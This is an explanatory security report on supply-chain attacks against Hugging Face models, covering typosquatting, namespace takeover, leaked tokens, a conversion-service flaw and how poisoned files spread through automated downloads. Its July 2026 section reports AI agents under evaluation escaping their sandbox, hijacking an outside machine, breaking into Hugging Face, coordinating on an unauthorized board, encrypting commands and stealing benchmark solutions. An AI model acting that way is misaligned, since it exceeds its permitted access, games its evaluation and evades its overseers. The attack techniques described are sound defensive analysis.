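*Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published search for typosquatting on Hugging Face. The study compared more than a million models with the 100 most downloaded, and about 220,000 datasets with the 100 top trending. It also searched for imitations among the names of organizations, the shared accounts that companies and teams use to publish.

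| What they examined | Number examined | Lookalikes found | Lookalikes that seemed harmful or deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful characteristics |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% showed signs of intentional impersonation, judging from a sample |
| Organizations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

About one model in 650 was a lookalike. The 10.4% that seemed harmful comes to roughly 164 models, or 16 in every 100,000. This falls within the range of 1 to 40 in 100,000 for malicious repositories of all kinds, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a model can have "suspicious" characteristics without containing a payload, and many malicious models don't imitate anything. For organizations, 4.8% is 14 or 15 accounts. Li and colleagues reported all the suspicious cases to Hugging Face.

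Their search could also have missed some of the most effective impostors, because comparing names with the 100 most downloaded models leaves out copies of new models. Privacy Filter was at most a few weeks old when somebody copied it. A new release is an attractive target because few people know its correct address yet.

Lookalikes are harder to detect on a model hub than in a registry of ordinary software. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) explains that a slightly altered name is a warning sign for a software package but normal for a model. People who fine-tune or convert a model usually keep its name and add a few words. One of the anthfu repositories was called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF, which looks much like the name of a legitimate derived model. A detector that flagged every near match would flag thousands of legitimate models along with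 the few impostors.

*ConfuGuard* (2025) points out that two-part addresses, which name a publisher and a model, leave more room for lookalikes because an attacker can imitate either part or both. Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated the publisher's name and kept the model's name unchanged, so a detector that looked only for misspelled model names would have missed it.

### What a verified badge proves

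Attackers can also take the name of a company that has no account on the hub, or choose a name close to one that a company already uses there. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024) found that any user, with any email address, could create an organization on Hugging Face under any unused name. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face* lists repositories that used the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe, and reports that several hosted malicious code.

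One of Protect AI's examples, alshaya/mobilenet, claimed to come from the retailer Alshaya Group. Loading its weights file sent the user's environment variables to an outside server. Developers often keep access keys in these variables, which programs read from the operating system. Another account, facebook-llama, imitated meta-llama, where Meta publishes its Llama models. Its custom_code repository contained code that contacted an outside server, and that code would have run for a user who trusted Meta enough to turn on `trust_remote_code`.

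A fake organization can attract employees of the company it impersonates, as well as customers. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* describes engineers who join an organization because they believe their employer runs it, then upload their models there. The attacker can read and change everything they upload. The company may later download its own model with the attacker's changes, even if it never uses models from strangers. The post describes this as the most effective way its author had found to get a malicious model in front of people.

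Hugging Face verifies organizations and displays a badge on their pages. The badge is useful evidence that the account belongs to the organization it names, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked the files. It would stay on the page if somebody stole a verified publisher's password and uploaded a malicious version. A missing badge is weak evidence of fraud, since many legitimate models come from individuals and small teams that have never sought verification.

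The badge also helps only people who look for it. Protect AI warned that users could easily overlook a missing one, and that a program downloading a model had no way to tell whether the publisher was verified. Hugging Face may have changed this since then, but developers would still have to make their programs check. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns of use in 1,156 Python files from 817 GitHub projects that referred to flagged models. None of the patterns included a check on where the model came from. Projects that use flagged models may be less careful than others, so the result doesn't describe all developers.

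Copying the full address from the publisher's own website or release announcement is a better defense against impostors than relying on the trending list. Anyone who copied the address openai/privacy-filter from OpenAI's announcement would have downloaded the real model, no matter which repository was trending first. The address is safe only while the publisher controls the namespace.

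## How can a model that people already use be taken over?

When publishers have deleted or renamed their Hugging Face accounts, other people have been able to register the old names. The new owner of a name controls every address that begins with it, including addresses that developers wrote into their programs years earlier. This is called a namespace takeover. Unlike an impostor, the new owner doesn't have to attract users, because programs are already requesting those addresses. An attacker can also take over a model by stealing the publisher's access key or breaking into the hub's own systems.

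### When the publisher deletes the account

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) use an invented dental company to explain the attack. Both work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

In their hypothetical example, DentalAI publishes toothfAIry, a model that finds cavities in dental images. Developers build the address DentalAI/toothfAIry into diagnostic tools and medical platforms. When DentalAI later deletes its account, programs that request the model get a 404 ("not found") error, and tools that depend on the download stop working.

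Deleting the account also releases the name. An attacker registers DentalAI, creates a repository called toothfAIry and uploads a compromised model. The address works again, and every program that still contains it downloads the attacker's files.

The team behind a well-maintained product would probably notice the 404 error and switch to another model before the attacker arrived, but a lot of published code has no active maintainer. The address can also be in a part of a project that few people run, such as a default setting or an example notebook. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in both. Someone who first tries an old project after the takeover never sees the error, and even someone who saw it earlier might just be pleased that the project works again.

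### When a redirect hides the change

In the second version of the story, a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI and moves DentalAI's models to its own account. The dental model's address becomes Dentalligence/toothfAIry. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one (status code 307). The redirect works on the website and in the common libraries, so existing tools keep running and their developers have no reason to change anything. The administrators then delete the old DentalAI account.

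The redirect lasts only until someone registers DentalAI and creates a new toothfAIry there. Hugging Face then stops redirecting the old address and serves the new repository instead. Programs that use the old address get the attacker's model at their next download, without any error.

This version is more dangerous because the redirect lets people keep using the old address until the attack, while a deletion drives many of them away. A convincing fake is also easier to build, because the attacker can copy the genuine model from its new address and add a payload, so that the dental tool still finds cavities. After a deletion, the attacker would need a copy that somebody had saved earlier.

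Developers can spot the risk before an attack. Saraf and Balassiano give two signs: the model's address redirects to a different author, and the old author's page no longer exists. Both signs disappear once an attacker registers the old author's name.

Redirects have not always worked in every tool. *How to change your username*, a 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum, describes a 2022 case where an old address worked in a browser and in git but failed in `from_pretrained`. Hugging Face fixed a related fault in its download library that August. The fix kept users' programs working, but it also removed an error that would have prompted them to update the address.

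### Tests on Google's and Microsoft's platforms

Saraf and Balassiano carried out the attack on two commercial services. The first was Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building and running machine-learning models. Its catalogue, the Model Garden, lets customers choose a Hugging Face model and start it on Google's servers in a few steps. A green check mark beside a model means Google has verified that the model can run on Vertex AI. As with the badge on Hugging Face's organization pages, users could easily mistake the mark for a sign that the model is safe.

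The two researchers looked up the author of every model in the catalogue on Hugging Face. They found several models that Google still listed and marked as verified although the author's account was gone. They registered an account under one of those authors' names, created a model with the same name as the original and put a reverse shell in it. When Vertex AI deployed it, the machine connected to their server and gave them access to the environment that hosted the model.

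That environment was a dedicated container, an isolated compartment with limited scope inside Google's cloud, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could have reached other customers, or even the rest of the same customer's account. But a model's container normally handles whatever people send to the model, which in the dental example would be patients' images.

The researchers repeated the test on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent platform. They again found several models whose author names were unclaimed, registered one of the names and uploaded a model with a reverse shell. This gave them the permissions of the Azure endpoint, the service that runs the model and answers requests. They describe this as an initial access point into the user's Azure environment. How far an attacker could go from there would depend on what the customer had allowed the endpoint to do.

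Both tests show that every step of the takeover works on a large commercial platform. Saraf and Balassiano don't say whether the payload was in a pickle or in remote code, so it's unclear which loading rules would have stopped it. They also don't say whether any other customer deployed the models before they removed the backdoors. That information would have been a rare measurement of how many people use an abandoned model.

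Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans its catalogue daily for orphaned models, whose authors have disappeared. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", and customers can no longer deploy them. This removes most of the risk, since an attacker would have to register an abandoned name before the next scan. If the scan checks only whether the author exists, it would miss an attacker who did so, because the name would have an owner again. Saraf and Balassiano don't describe what else Google compares. They also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions a new defense only at Google.

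Kaggle, another Google-owned platform, offers thousands of models from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano found several there with reusable names, though they don't report testing an attack. People who use such catalogues may never visit Hugging Face, and they see a large cloud company's name beside the model.

The researchers also searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, for projects that download models from Hugging Face. They collected the model names in the code and checked whether each author's account was gone, leaving its name open for anyone to register. Thousands of projects contained at least one such name, including well-known projects with many stars. This figure counts projects rather than people at risk, and many of the projects could use the same abandoned model.

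### An earlier warning

The technique predates 2025. Garrett Calpouzos, a researcher at the software-security company Sonatype, called it "repo-jacking by another name" in Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*. Repo-jacking is the same attack on source code, in which somebody registers a developer's former username on a site such as GitHub and recreates the developer's old projects under it.

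The security company Legit Security had already applied this technique to models in 2023, calling it AIJacking. Its *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted* describes a test in which the researchers renamed one of their own accounts. Hugging Face redirected requests for the old name, but it also let a new account register that name, which broke the redirect.

The researchers then looked for real accounts in the same position. Hugging Face had no public archive of former names, so they used the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of websites. They collected model names from copies of Hugging Face's listings on several dates, starting with 2020, and requested each one. When a request led to a redirect, they treated the account as a possible target and checked that its name had changed. They found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected many more, because the archive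 had not saved every page.

The best-known target was ai-forever, formerly named sberbank-ai, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. Legit Security registered the name sberbank-ai, which gave it control of the old addresses.

The Information, a technology news site, reports Legit Security's claim that an attacker could have corrupted hundreds of thousands of developers' apps this way. That figure probably counts each download as a separate app, and some of the 250,000 downloads must have used the new address, which the takeover didn't affect. The test shows that an attacker could take over a widely used name, but it didn't measure how many programs still depended on that name.

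Legit Security counted "tens" of publishers' accounts, while Unit 42 counted "thousands" of software projects that contain references to publishers, so the figures don't show that the problem grew between 2023 and 2025.

### Who may reuse an old name?

Hugging Face's current rule on account names is only partly public. According to a reply in *Claiming inactive username*, another forum thread, the company neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names. A publisher who merely stops uploading is therefore not exposed to this attack. The danger begins when the owner deletes or renames the account, which a careful administrator might do to tidy up.

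When Saraf and Balassiano ran their tests, anyone could claim a deleted name. For renamed accounts, Hugging Face told Legit Security, which had reported the problem, that it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models and datasets, according to The Information. But this mechanism had not protected sberbank-ai, and Hugging Face added that name to its blocklist by hand after the report. Either 250,000 downloads were too few to qualify, or the mechanism had failed.

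GitHub's *Renaming an organization* sets out a more explicit rule. Anyone may register an organization's old name after a rename. But if a project had more than 100 clones (complete copies that people make of it) in the week before the rename, GitHub permanently retires the combination of old owner and project name. A stranger who registers the old name then can't recreate the project at the address that other people's software depends on. A similar rule at Hugging Face would very likely have covered the most popular models under sberbank-ai.

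Some software registries go about it differently and keep a placeholder under a vacated name, which Calpouzos calls a "security-holding" package.

Hugging Face may have tightened its rule on freed names without announcing it. Its *Repository Settings* explains who may rename or transfer a repository, but not what happens to a name that becomes free. In the 2026 thread on usernames, a forum member who doesn't work for the company gathered everything they could find on the subject. They found a promise that old addresses redirect when a publisher renames a single repository, but nothing comparable for an organization that changes its name, and no statement of how long any redirect would last. They also thought Hugging Face might reserve some deleted names internally.

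Staff sometimes reassign names too. A user called MaxwellMeyer had given his personal account his company's name, PramaLLC, and had already used the one name change Hugging Face allows. An employee renamed the account so that the company could register the name as an organization. Debian, a project that maintains a free operating system, found that somebody else already held its name (Kastner, 2025, *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*). Hugging Face had Kastner create a temporary organization, DebianOrg, as a first step toward claiming the original. People with a debian.org email address would eventually join it automatically.

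Both requests were reasonable, and a claim based on a web domain is much harder to fake than a new account. The requests also show that a Hugging Face name can legitimately pass from one holder to another.

### Has an attacker done this?

Legit Security and Unit 42 both describe takeovers that their own researchers carried out. Neither reports that an attacker had done the same earlier, and no malicious namespace takeover on Hugging Face appears to be publicly known.

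This is weak evidence that none has happened. In the redirect version, users see no error, so victims might learn that a model had infected them but not that someone else had taken over its address. A scanner that caught the payload would just record another malicious model with an ordinary name. Outsiders would also struggle to look for past cases, since Legit Security, relying on archived web pages, could reconstruct only part of the list of old names.

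The attack's absence may have more to do with its limits than with how hard it is to detect. An attacker has to wait for a publisher with many users to give up its name, which busy publishers rarely do. Typosquatting, by contrast, works at any time and against any model, and attackers have used it repeatedly.

### Stolen publisher tokens

A publisher who keeps the name can still lose control of the files. Programs sign in to Hugging Face with an access token, a secret string used in place of a password. Anyone who has a token with read permission can use it to download private files, and write permission also lets them upload new versions. Developers sometimes paste a token into their code while testing and then publish the code with the token still in it.

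In November 2023 the security company Lasso Security searched Hugging Face and GitHub for exposed access tokens. It found 1,681 valid ones, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and VMware, according to SecurityWeek. Lasso reported that 655 users' tokens had write permission, and that 77 of those tokens could write to organizations' repositories. Those 77 matter most for a takeover of popular models, because the best-known models belong to organizations.

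The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace API token exposure* reports that the exposed tokens gave full access to the repositories of Bloom, Pythia and Meta's Llama, all well-known families of language models. An attacker using these tokens could have uploaded an altered model to the real address under the publisher's name. Even developers who had copied the address from the publisher's announcement would have downloaded the altered model, unless they had pinned an earlier revision.

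The publisher is more likely to notice this than a namespace takeover, because the upload appears in the repository's history as a new revision and the publisher's staff still work with the repository. They can restore the old files and cancel the token. But the harmful version might stay up for hours or days, long enough for a popular model to be downloaded many times.

Lasso's figures are nearly three years old and don't show how many usable tokens are exposed today. On 12 June 2026, Hugging Face (2026) gave organizations on its Enterprise plan a safer way to automate uploads by introducing service accounts. A service account belongs to the organization, so an automated upload no longer has to run under one employee's identity. It still needs a credential, which somebody could publish by accident.

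### The conversion service

Hugging Face runs its own programs that open files from strangers, and a malicious file can attack those programs just as it attacks a user's computer. An early example came from a service meant to make models safer by converting PyTorch weights to safetensors. A bot then offered the converted weights to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

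In 2024 HiddenLayer, the company that later found the fake Privacy Filter, showed how an attacker could abuse the conversion service. Converting a pickle involves loading it, which can run code its author put there. The researchers built a malicious PyTorch model that let them imitate the conversion bot, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. They could then send pull requests in the bot's name.

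According to HiddenLayer's summary, reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks*, the attacker could send pull requests with data of their choosing to any repository on the site and hijack any model submitted for conversion. The hijacking is worse because it doesn't require an owner's approval. Owners still had to accept the pull requests, but many would have trusted a proposal from Hugging Face's official bot to replace a risky format with a safe one.

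The new file's safetensors format would have given little protection, since it doesn't stop an attacker from changing the weights. An owner who compared only the file types would have thought the new file was safer.

HiddenLayer described what an attacker could do, not an actual attack. The case is now in the past, but intruders got into Hugging Face through a similar weakness two years later.

### The July 2026 intrusion

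In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. It followed on 27 July with *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which gives a detailed timeline. Schneier (2026) reproduces the second report's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

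OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems built from real software flaws, to measure how well its models could attack software. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the agents being tested ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model, with reduced safeguards against writing attack code. Hugging Face believes the agents inferred that it might host the solutions and hacked it to steal them.

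The agents were supposed to work in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. OpenAI states that they got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the system that supplied them with software packages. They then took over an outside machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), anyone on the internet could have run code there. The agents used that machine as their base for the attack on Hugging Face.

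The agents entered through two weaknesses in the service that processes datasets people upload. One involved HDF5, a file format for large collections of numbers, which allows a file to refer to data stored elsewhere. When a dataset referred to files on Hugging Face's own machine, the service returned their contents, including passwords and tokens. The other involved Jinja2, the template language that GGUF models use for chat templates. A template in a dataset's settings ran the agents' code inside Hugging Face's network.

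From there the agents gained control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems and moved through several internal clusters (groups of connected servers) over a weekend. They also reached the internal network and what Hugging Face calls its "source-control supply chain", the systems that manage its own code. They got their results out by writing them into datasets on Hugging Face and reading them from outside.

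Redwood Research's *Hugging Face incident*, based on an outside investigation, estimates that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. They came from a group of about 1,200 that had been exchanging messages on an unauthorized board.

OpenAI took some time to connect its test with the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face after the disclosure on 16 July to ask whether OpenAI was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help canceling Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them, and OpenAI realized that the two incidents were the same.

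### Did the agents change any models?

Hugging Face's notice of 16 July reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It makes a stronger claim about the company's own software, saying that its container images and published packages were "verified clean". This means that investigators had checked the software and ruled out a change, whereas they had only found no sign of one in the models, datasets and Spaces.

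The account of 27 July adds that the agents had read five customer datasets, which appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related test. Hugging Face says that no other customer's models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about search queries.

These conclusions rest mainly on logs. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their records from the outside machine they had used as a base. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and compared them with its server logs. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and Hugging Face used an open-weight language model, GLM-5.2, to decipher most of them.

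Two independent sets of records are a much stronger basis for the reconstruction than one, especially as the agents didn't control all of Hugging Face's logs. But the reconstruction covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of the commands. Any action missing from both sets of records would be missing from the reconstruction.

Hugging Face also revised its 27 July account after publication. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes corrections to the length of the campaign, the description of the datasets and the role of outside companies. None of these corrections bears directly on whether the agents altered models.

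The outside investigation doesn't settle the matter, because it focused on the agents rather than the hub's contents. Redwood Research and METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, conducted it jointly. According to METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026), it mostly covered 7 to 13 July. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

The agents were apparently looking for solutions to a test, and a poisoned language model would not have helped them find any. Together with the logs, this makes undetected changes to public models unlikely. The most direct check would be to compare today's files with copies from before 9 July. Anyone who kept a copy of a model can do this for that model by comparing hashes.

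Hugging Face closed the two openings, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. An intruder could have used the same foothold to look for a way to poison models, and might have had the whole weekend before anyone intervened.

### What the attacker needs

The routes differ greatly in cost and in the number of people they could reach.

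| Route | What the attacker needs | Users exposed | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a deleted account | A new account and a name that the hub has released | People running software or catalogues that still contain the dead address | Unit 42's tests in 2025 |
| Old name of a renamed account or a model that has moved | The same, while the redirect still works | Everyone who still uses the old address | Legit Security's test in 2023 |
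| Leaked write token | One valid token | Everyone who downloads the publisher's newest revision | 655 users' tokens with write permission in 2023 |
| Conversion service | A malicious model to submit | Users of converted models, and of models whose owners accept the bot's change | HiddenLayer's test in 2024 |
| Break-in at the hub | A flaw in the hub's systems and the skill to move through them | Potentially every user | The July 2026 intrusion, with no known change to public models |

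Taking an old name is the easiest route because registering an account requires no hacking. It mostly threatens people who run old code or rely on a catalogue that somebody else maintains. A team that uses a current model from an active publisher faces little risk if its software uses the model's current address.

For that team, a stolen token is the more realistic danger. It requires only one mistake by one person with write access, and larger publishers have more such people. The publisher will probably notice a stolen token eventually, but there may be nobody to notice a namespace takeover, because the original publisher has left or now works under another name. The attacker can then keep the old address for as long as the hub allows.

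A break-in at the hub is the hardest to carry out and could affect the most people. Users can do little to prevent one and depend largely on the hub's investigation to learn whether the attacker changed anything.

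## How far does one poisoned repository travel through automated downloads?

However an attacker gets control of a repository, the harmful file reaches a computer only when that computer next downloads it. Many downloads are automated pulls, which software makes without anyone looking at the repository. Hugging Face's published download count for each model is a poor guide to how many computers a poisoned file would reach. A study of where flagged models appear in public code is more informative, though it also has gaps. A rough calculation suggests that if a popular model were poisoned for 18 hours, the payload would run on between a few dozen and a few thousand machines, depending mostly on how those machines load the model.

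### What starts an automated pull?

Automated tests are a common source of these downloads. Software teams run them whenever somebody changes the code, often on a rented machine that starts with an empty disk, so every run downloads the model again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, whose tests download OPT-125M, a small language model that few people use.

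Container builds also download models. A container image packages an application with everything it needs, so a team can build it once and run it on many machines. If the build downloads a model, the model's files become part of the image. Other teams leave the model out and have the application download it at startup. This keeps the image small, but every new machine has to contact the hub. A busy service may start new machines several times a day as traffic rises, and a deployment from a cloud catalogue can also trigger a download.

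Some companies also schedule a job to retrain a model every night or every week on their latest data, starting each time from the same public model. Nobody looks at the repository before the job runs.

| Event | When it downloads the model | How long a poisoned copy stays in use |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | At every run, if the machine starts empty | Until the test machine shuts down |
| Container build | When the team rebuilds the image | Until the team rebuilds the image again and replaces the running copies |
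| Server start | On starting, if the cache is empty or out of date | Until the first restart after the publisher repairs the repository |
| Scheduled training | At the start of a run, if the cache is empty or out of date | Until the next run, though the newly trained model may keep altered weights |

Running a test machine for only ten minutes gives it little protection, because a payload that runs during loading can copy a password in seconds.

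Coding agents are adding to this traffic. Hugging Face's analysis of its platform from January to August 2026, summarized in news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), describes agents as an emerging direct source of requests to the hub.

### When does a changed file replace the cached copy?

According to Hugging Face, the cache stores a file only once if it is identical in two revisions. So when a publisher saves a new revision of a model, a machine that has kept its cache downloads only the files that changed.

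Most new revisions are harmless. YOLO11, for example, is a popular family of models that find objects in images. Its developer, Ultralytics, hosts the official repository, and the history displayed by Palo Alto Networks consists largely of small documentation edits, including one on 3 July 2026 that restored a row of badges. A program that already has the weights keeps using them after such an edit.

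An attacker's change can be just as small. A Python file with a payload might be a few kilobytes, compared with several gigabytes for the weights, so the update would download almost instantly, without a delay that someone might notice.

A program that is already running usually keeps the weights in memory and doesn't contact the hub again until it next loads the model. A running server would therefore download the poisoned file if it crashed and restarted during an 18-hour attack, but not if it ran without interruption.

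When the publisher restores the clean file, an affected machine likewise gets it only at its next check. Hugging Face explains that the library keeps the previous version on disk in case somebody needs it again, so the poisoned file stays in the cache even after programs that request `main` stop loading it. A program pinned to the poisoned revision would keep loading it, because the library can find a full commit hash in the cache without checking the hub for the newest revision.

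### What does a download count measure?

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting each request for certain "query files", according to its *Models Download Stats*. The query files depend on the kind of model, and the default is a settings file such as `config.json`. If requests for every file counted, one download of a model with weights split across 30 files could be recorded as 30. A GET request, which fetches a file, counts the same as a HEAD request, which fetches only the file's details.

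The library sends a HEAD request to check for a newer version, and that request can count as a download. A server that restarts ten times a day can therefore add ten downloads to the total without receiving a new file, and a project that runs its tests 200 times a day can add 200.

Hugging Face's public download figures "are not deduplicated by user", according to its *Publisher Analytics*. Publishers can buy a log of individual requests as an add-on to the Enterprise Plus plan. The log replaces each account or network address with a code, so the publisher can tell users apart without identifying them. After an attack, a publisher with these logs could estimate how many users had requested the poisoned model.

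Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more cautiously. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, everything one network address downloads within five minutes counts as a single download. That removes some repetition, but a server that restarts every hour and downloads the dataset each time would still add 24 downloads a day.

A model's download count can also be too low. A reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* explains that a program adds nothing to the count if it downloads only the weights and never requests the query file. A company's private mirror or a container image can also spread a model to thousands of machines after a single download.

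Hugging Face provides two download totals. The public downloads field covers only the previous 30 days, as Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. The other total is all-time, but a user who recorded it every day reports in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that it sometimes fell.

### How concentrated are downloads?

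A small number of models receive about half of the downloads on Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at the company, used its internal records to count downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, with at most one per user per day. Of the 2.2 billion downloads they counted, 49.6% went to 2,875 models, about 0.15% of the 1.88 million on the hub. Each of these models was among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week.

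Downloads are even more concentrated in other counts. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Hugging Face data in which about 200 models received nearly half of all downloads. theCUBE Research reported that by August 2026, when the hub had 2.96 million models, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads and about 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* found that 50 publishers received 80.22% of downloads.

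An attacker would therefore achieve very little by poisoning a repository chosen at random, and far more by controlling the account of one of the top 50 publishers. Some of these publishers mainly repackage other people's models. Longpre and colleagues found that three such groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together received over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Many people who use a well-known developer's model download it from one of these groups rather than from the developer.

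Automated pulls also keep old models near the top of the download rankings. No model released in 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded by August, according to news.baeke.info. Longpre and colleagues attribute the large raw counts of models from before 2023 to outdated software that keeps loading them without any meaningful use, so in some analyses they count only downloads in a model's first year. That is a sensible measure of popularity, but it would understate exposure to an attack, because a machine that loads a forgotten model can still run the code inside it.

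### Where do flagged models appear?

Download counts don't show where a model ends up. Nguyen and colleagues at Adelaide University looked for the 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's database in other people's work. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name and looked for packages from the projects where a name appeared. They also searched Hugging Face for derived models that listed a flagged model as their base and for Spaces whose code mentioned one.

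| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | What contained or used them |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories, with 21,313 mentions |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 projects |
| Derived models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

More than three-quarters of the flagged models did not appear in public code on GitHub, and fewer than one in a hundred had a recorded derived model. This is consistent with downloads being concentrated in a small share of the hub's models, while most have hardly any users.

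The packages may matter more than their small number suggests, because most were container images, and a popular image can run on thousands of machines. The 43 flagged derived models are probably an undercount, since models are flagged only after someone scans them.

The most mentioned model was hf-internal-testing/tiny-random-OnnxStableDiffusionPipeline, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories. Hugging Face published this tiny model for testing software, and projects mostly use it in automated tests. Its high count is good evidence that tests cause many automated downloads.

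Nguyen and colleagues describe YOLO11 as the most widely reused flagged model, "with 100 direct children and over 54,000 downloads". The 54,000 must be downloads of YOLO11 itself, not of its 100 derived models, because all 419 derived models in the study had only 22,963 downloads between them.

The download total for the derived models may be too low because Hugging Face doesn't track downloads for some repositories, including Mobilint's *YOLO11n*, a version of a YOLO11 model for Mobilint's own chips. But on the available figures, the derived models had far fewer downloads than the most popular flagged originals.

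### Four patterns in the code

To find out how programmers use flagged models, the Adelaide team replaced every flagged name in 1,156 Python files, excluding tests, with the same placeholder. A program turned each file into a graph of how values and decisions moved through the code, and an algorithm searched the graphs for arrangements that often appeared around the placeholder. It found 809. The team removed those that were part of larger ones and sorted the remaining 195 into four patterns.

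| Pattern | What the code does | Highest count for one arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct usage | Gives the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads it | 121, in projects using Transformers |
| Local propagation | Stores the name in a variable, or uses it to build a file path, before loading | 115, in projects using Transformers |
| Method propagation | Passes the name through a function that the programmer wrote | 5, in projects using Ultralytics' library |
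| Condition-guarded propagation | Downloads or loads the model only if some condition holds | 34, in projects with no identifiable main library |

Direct usage is the easiest to review because the name and the loading function are on the same line. In one example, that line also sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

With local propagation, a reviewer has to trace the name through the program. In one project, the code downloads a file from a flagged repository, stores its location in a variable and passes that to `joblib.load`. The line that calls `joblib.load` mentions neither Hugging Face nor the model, but it opens a pickle, since joblib uses that format. Method propagation makes the connection even harder to see, because the code may pass the name into a function in one file and on to the loader in another.

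The conditions in the fourth pattern only chose between models, looked for an existing copy or read a setting that turned downloads on. None of them was a safety check, though the code can look as if it includes one. A program that downloads only when it finds no file on disk won't receive a later poisoned revision, but it also won't receive the repair if the file it already has is poisoned.

None of the recurring code patterns compared a file's hash with an expected value or checked the publisher's signature. The algorithm searched for common patterns, so it could have missed a few projects that each wrote their own check. The result still suggests that such checks are rare in code that uses flagged models.

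### Would the code trigger the flagged problem?

A program can mention a risky model and still load it safely, so the team examined the places where code loaded a flagged model through a library that the reported problem could affect. They found 554 of these load paths and judged that 553 met the conditions for the problem to occur.

Of the 553 paths, 533 involved pickles or similar files. In 272 of these, the program called `pipeline` from Transformers or `YOLO` from Ultralytics, which the team classed as having no safeguard against unsafe files. In the other 261, the program left out a safeguard or turned it off, for example by calling `from_pretrained` without requiring safetensors. In the remaining 20, the program loaded Keras or TensorFlow models containing operations that could cause harm during use.

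The team counted a missing option as unsafe, so these figures don't mean that 99% of programs would run a poisoned file. Current versions of PyTorch use the restricted loader unless a program turns it off, so a call to `torch.load` with no option is dangerous mainly on machines with an older version. The published figures don't separate programs that turned a safeguard off from those that never mentioned it.

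In 48 load paths, the programmer had explicitly set `trust_remote_code=True`. These programs would run a malicious Python file from the repository with any version of PyTorch.

### One sentiment classifier, layer by layer

The study's main example, under the shortened name lxyuan/distilbert-student, is a classifier that labels text in any of a dozen languages as positive, neutral or negative. *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, published by lxyuan, includes a training log from May 2023 that records about 33 minutes of training and ends with the Transformers library saving the weights to `pytorch_model.bin`. Nothing in the log suggests sabotage, and the file is a pickle because the library saved it in that format.

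The model card also has sample code that passes the model's name to `pipeline` without specifying a revision. Programmers often copy such samples, which may be one reason the name appeared 594 times in 449 GitHub repositories, more than the name of any other flagged model except test models.

One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, an open-source tool for automating office tasks. The classifier's name appears in its Hugging Face plugin, and the project publishes container images from the same code. Nguyen and colleagues count five repositories that publish images containing the model. But the Activepieces plugin is written in TypeScript, which has no built-in way to open a Python pickle. The plugin presumably sends text to a copy of the model on another server, in which case a payload would run on that server rather than in the container.

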